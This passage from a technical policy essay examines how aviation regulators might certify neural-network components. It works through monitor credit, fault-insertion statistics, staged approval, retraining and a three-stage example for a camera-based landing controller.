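EASA's cap is simple to apply and does not require estimating how often a neural network fails, but it takes little account of the design around the network. In conventional systems, engineers can often assign a part a lower level if another, independent part would also have to fail before a catastrophe. EASA does not allow such reductions for parts within a learned component. On a strict reading, a learned controller that could crash the aircraft would remain at level A even if it had a level A monitor and backup, so the cap would exclude it.

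ASTM's standard for run-time assurance gives credit for such safeguards, and the Military Aviation Authority encourages them. The FAA reasonably asks why a backup that can guarantee safety is not the main system. For a landing controller the answer is easy, because climbing away is safe but does not get the passengers to the ground. The question is harder to answer for automation that replaces the crew, because its backup has to fly to an airport and land. The manufacturer must therefore explain what the learned system adds that justifies its extra risk.

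If a standard gives credit for monitors, the credit should depend on how many failures they demonstrably catch. For a catastrophic failure condition, and assuming that the backup always works, the requirement is:

failure rate of the learned part × share of failures the monitor misses ≤ 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Engineers can estimate the second factor, the share of faults the monitor misses, by inserting faults in a simulator. If the monitor catches all of n independent faults, the 95% upper confidence limit on that share is about 3/n. Engineers can then use this limit to set the allowed failure rate of the learned part, and use the zero-failure bound to calculate how much flying is needed to demonstrate that rate.

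| Inserted faults, all caught | Upper limit on the share missed | Failure rate allowed for the learned part, per hour | Failure-free hours needed to show it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |

Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. The last row is feasible for a large test programme, which makes this the most practical route to broad authority. But the result covers only the kinds of fault that engineers thought to insert. A cautious regulator might therefore keep EASA's cap until real flights have shown that the inserted faults resemble real ones.

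### One approval or several

An authority normally approves a design for its full use and then monitors it in service. For a learned system, it could instead approve a limited use, collect evidence and decide later whether to allow more. In its roadmap, the FAA suggests a similar approach, with early experience coming from experimental aircraft and small drones. ETOPS is a precedent from conventional engineering.

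Introducing the system in stages lets a manufacturer gain experience from real use while a pilot or an operating limit contains the failures. But every stage needs its own safety assessment, and some evidence stops being useful when the system's role changes. Supervised control may be riskier than the stage before it if pilots become less attentive.

Commercial pressure is another problem. Once airlines have bought 1,000 aircraft expecting to fly them without pilots, an authority will find it hard to refuse the last stage or order a return to an earlier one. It would be in a stronger position if, before the first sale, it published the conditions for moving forward or back a stage.

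### Frozen models and approved retraining

The authorities agree that models should stay frozen for now, but they haven't settled how much certification work each retrained version needs. The FAA wants methods that are "sufficient and proportional" for a revision, since a slow process keeps known faults in service longer.

Suppose a fault causes one dangerous failure per million hours in a fleet that flies three million hours a year. If approval of a new version takes six months, the fleet can expect 1.5 such failures in the meantime. But a hasty update can cause more. Even if a comparison with the old version on 100,000 recorded hours found no new failures, the upper limit would be 3 × 10⁻⁵ additional failures per hour, which would allow 45 in six months. It is usually safer to narrow the operating domain at once, for instance by forbidding use of the camera in snow, and to test the replacement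 properly before releasing it.

Frequent updates also give a bad version more chances to pass. Suppose a manufacturer updates a network every month and each check has a 5% chance of passing a version that just misses the requirement. If all 12 versions were that bad, the chance that at least one would pass is:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

To keep the chance for the whole year at 5%, the engineers would need about 1.8 times as much failure-free evidence for each check. They would also have to replace the test data regularly.

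A manufacturer could agree on a retraining plan with the regulator in advance, with fixed tests and limits. Such a plan is reasonable if the new version has the same control authority, operating domain and computer as the old one. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA already expects an impact analysis if the computer or development environment changes. A plan for routine updates should not cover a wider domain, which needs new data and tests, or more control authority, which needs a new safety assessment.

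### Comparison with pilots or a fixed target

The Military Aviation Authority suggests that a system that replaces software or human decision-making may have to be "globally at least equivalent" to what it replaces. This test is more workable than a fixed limit for decisions such as where to divert, because nobody has ever set an allowed rate for pilots' bad decisions. A limit of 10⁻⁹ might rule out a system that decides much better than people do.

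The word "globally" allows a manufacturer to offset one risk against another. Suppose pilots have ten accidents in 100 million landings, eight from misjudging the weather and two from landing on the wrong surface. A learned system that had two weather accidents and six wrong-surface accidents over the same number of landings would reduce the total by a fifth but triple the wrong-surface accidents. An authority could accept this, but it should do so knowingly, so it needs a separate figure for each kind of accident.

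The comparison also depends on which pilots the authority chooses. Two rested airline pilots set a higher standard than one private pilot in bad weather. If pilots lose practice because automation does most of the landings, their performance falls and the system looks better without having improved, unless it is measured against a fixed target instead.

Both methods still require a great deal of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the system has at most one accident per 10 million landings, a manufacturer would need 30 million landings without an accident. A sensible standard would keep fixed limits for failures that engineers can define, such as loss of control near the ground, and compare the system's decisions with those of well-trained crews in the same simulated situations.

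### A landing system in three stages

A hypothetical airliner landing system, made up of the runway camera and a learned controller that steers towards the reported runway, shows how these choices fit together. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft makes 1.5 million flights a year. Each flight lasts two hours, so the limit for a catastrophic failure condition is again 2 × 10⁻⁹ per landing.

| Stage | New evidence | Earlier evidence that still counts | What sends it back |
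| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice on a display | Learning assurance, tests at unfamiliar airports, trials of whether pilots notice wrong guidance | Shadow flights with the same network, cameras and conditions | Position errors above the approved rate, or pilots who follow wrong guidance in simulator checks |
| Control under supervision | Simulated landings flown by the controller, a monitor and backup at level A, surprise takeovers by ordinary crews | Position errors recorded during the advice stage | Too many monitor interventions, or one dangerous error that only a pilot caught |
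| Control without a pilot | A backup that can land elsewhere, tests of all the pilot's other tasks, tests with a lost radio link | Supervised landings, with every pilot takeover replayed in a simulator | Any dangerous error that the monitor missed, or backup failures above the approved rate |

**Advice.** The pilot lands the aircraft and can compare the guidance with the view outside and the ordinary instruments. If trials show that pilots reliably notice errors, wrong guidance may count as a major failure condition. The network then needs level C, which is within EASA's cap. The aircraft record every reported position for comparison with satellite navigation, and the controller runs in shadow operation. If a year passes without a dangerous position error, the 95% upper confidence limit on their rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per landing. If the system fails the conditions for this stage, the manufacturer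 switches off the display and returns to shadow operation.

When the system controls the aircraft under supervision, the record of position estimates remains valid evidence about the controller's input if the network, the cameras and the mix of airports and weather have not changed. The manufacturer still needs simulated landings to test the controller itself. The crew trials have to include the other warnings that a real sensor fault would set off, which Boeing's tests of MCAS left out.

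The pilot becomes less effective as a safeguard as the aircraft nears the ground. An airliner on a normal approach descends about 12 feet per second, so the pilot has about 17 seconds to act from 200 feet but only four from 50 feet. The authority could first allow the controller to fly down to 200 feet and leave the landing to the pilot. Under EASA's present cap, this may be the lowest the controller can fly, and only if the effect of a wrong command above that height is no worse than major.

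Below 200 feet, approval would depend on the monitor. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 landings. The monitor could then miss at most one error in 50,000, and the manufacturer would have to show this by inserting about 150,000 faults and having the monitor catch them all. Supervised landings would test the claim on real errors, of which the fleet would produce about 150 a year. If the claim is right, the chance that the monitor misses any of those 150 is only 0.3%. A single error that a pilot caught and the monitor missed would therefore be strong evidence that the inserted faults were unrealistic, and a good reason to return the controller to only advising the pilots.

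The authority also needs a limit on how often the monitor intervenes. At one error in 10,000 landings, it would expect 12.5 interventions a month. With a limit of 22, a system performing as approved would reach the limit by chance in about 1% of months. If the error rate doubled, the system would have a 75% chance of reaching the limit in the first month and a 94% chance within two. A lower limit would detect trouble sooner but send back more systems that are performing as approved.

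**Control without a pilot.** The supervised landings still count as evidence, but they are a biased sample. Suppose pilots take over in the hardest 1% of landings, and the system would have crashed in one in 1,000 of those. Removing the pilots would then add 10⁻⁵ crashes per landing, or 5,000 times the limit, and none of these crashes would appear in the supervised record. Engineers can replay each takeover in a simulator to see what the system would have done.

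There are also still too few real errors to prove how well the monitor performs. If it catches all 150 in the first year, the upper bound on its miss rate is 2%. Multiplying that by the controller's error rate gives 2 × 10⁻⁶ undetected errors per landing, a thousand times the limit. The case for removing the pilot would still rest mainly on simulation, so cargo flights over thinly populated areas are a better place to start than passenger flights.

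The manufacturer must also replace what pilots do besides steering, such as noticing a vehicle on the runway, talking to controllers and deciding when to give up an approach. A person on the ground could take over some of this, but not in the last four seconds of the landing, when even a short delay in the radio link matters. The monitor and backup must handle those seconds without human help.

Returning from pilotless flight to supervised control requires a working cockpit and a pilot with recent practice. If the manufacturer has removed the controls or the airline has dismissed its crews, the authority can only ground the fleet, and the cost will make it hesitate. To avoid this, the authority could require aircraft to keep their controls, and airlines to keep enough trained pilots, for several years after the first pilotless flights.
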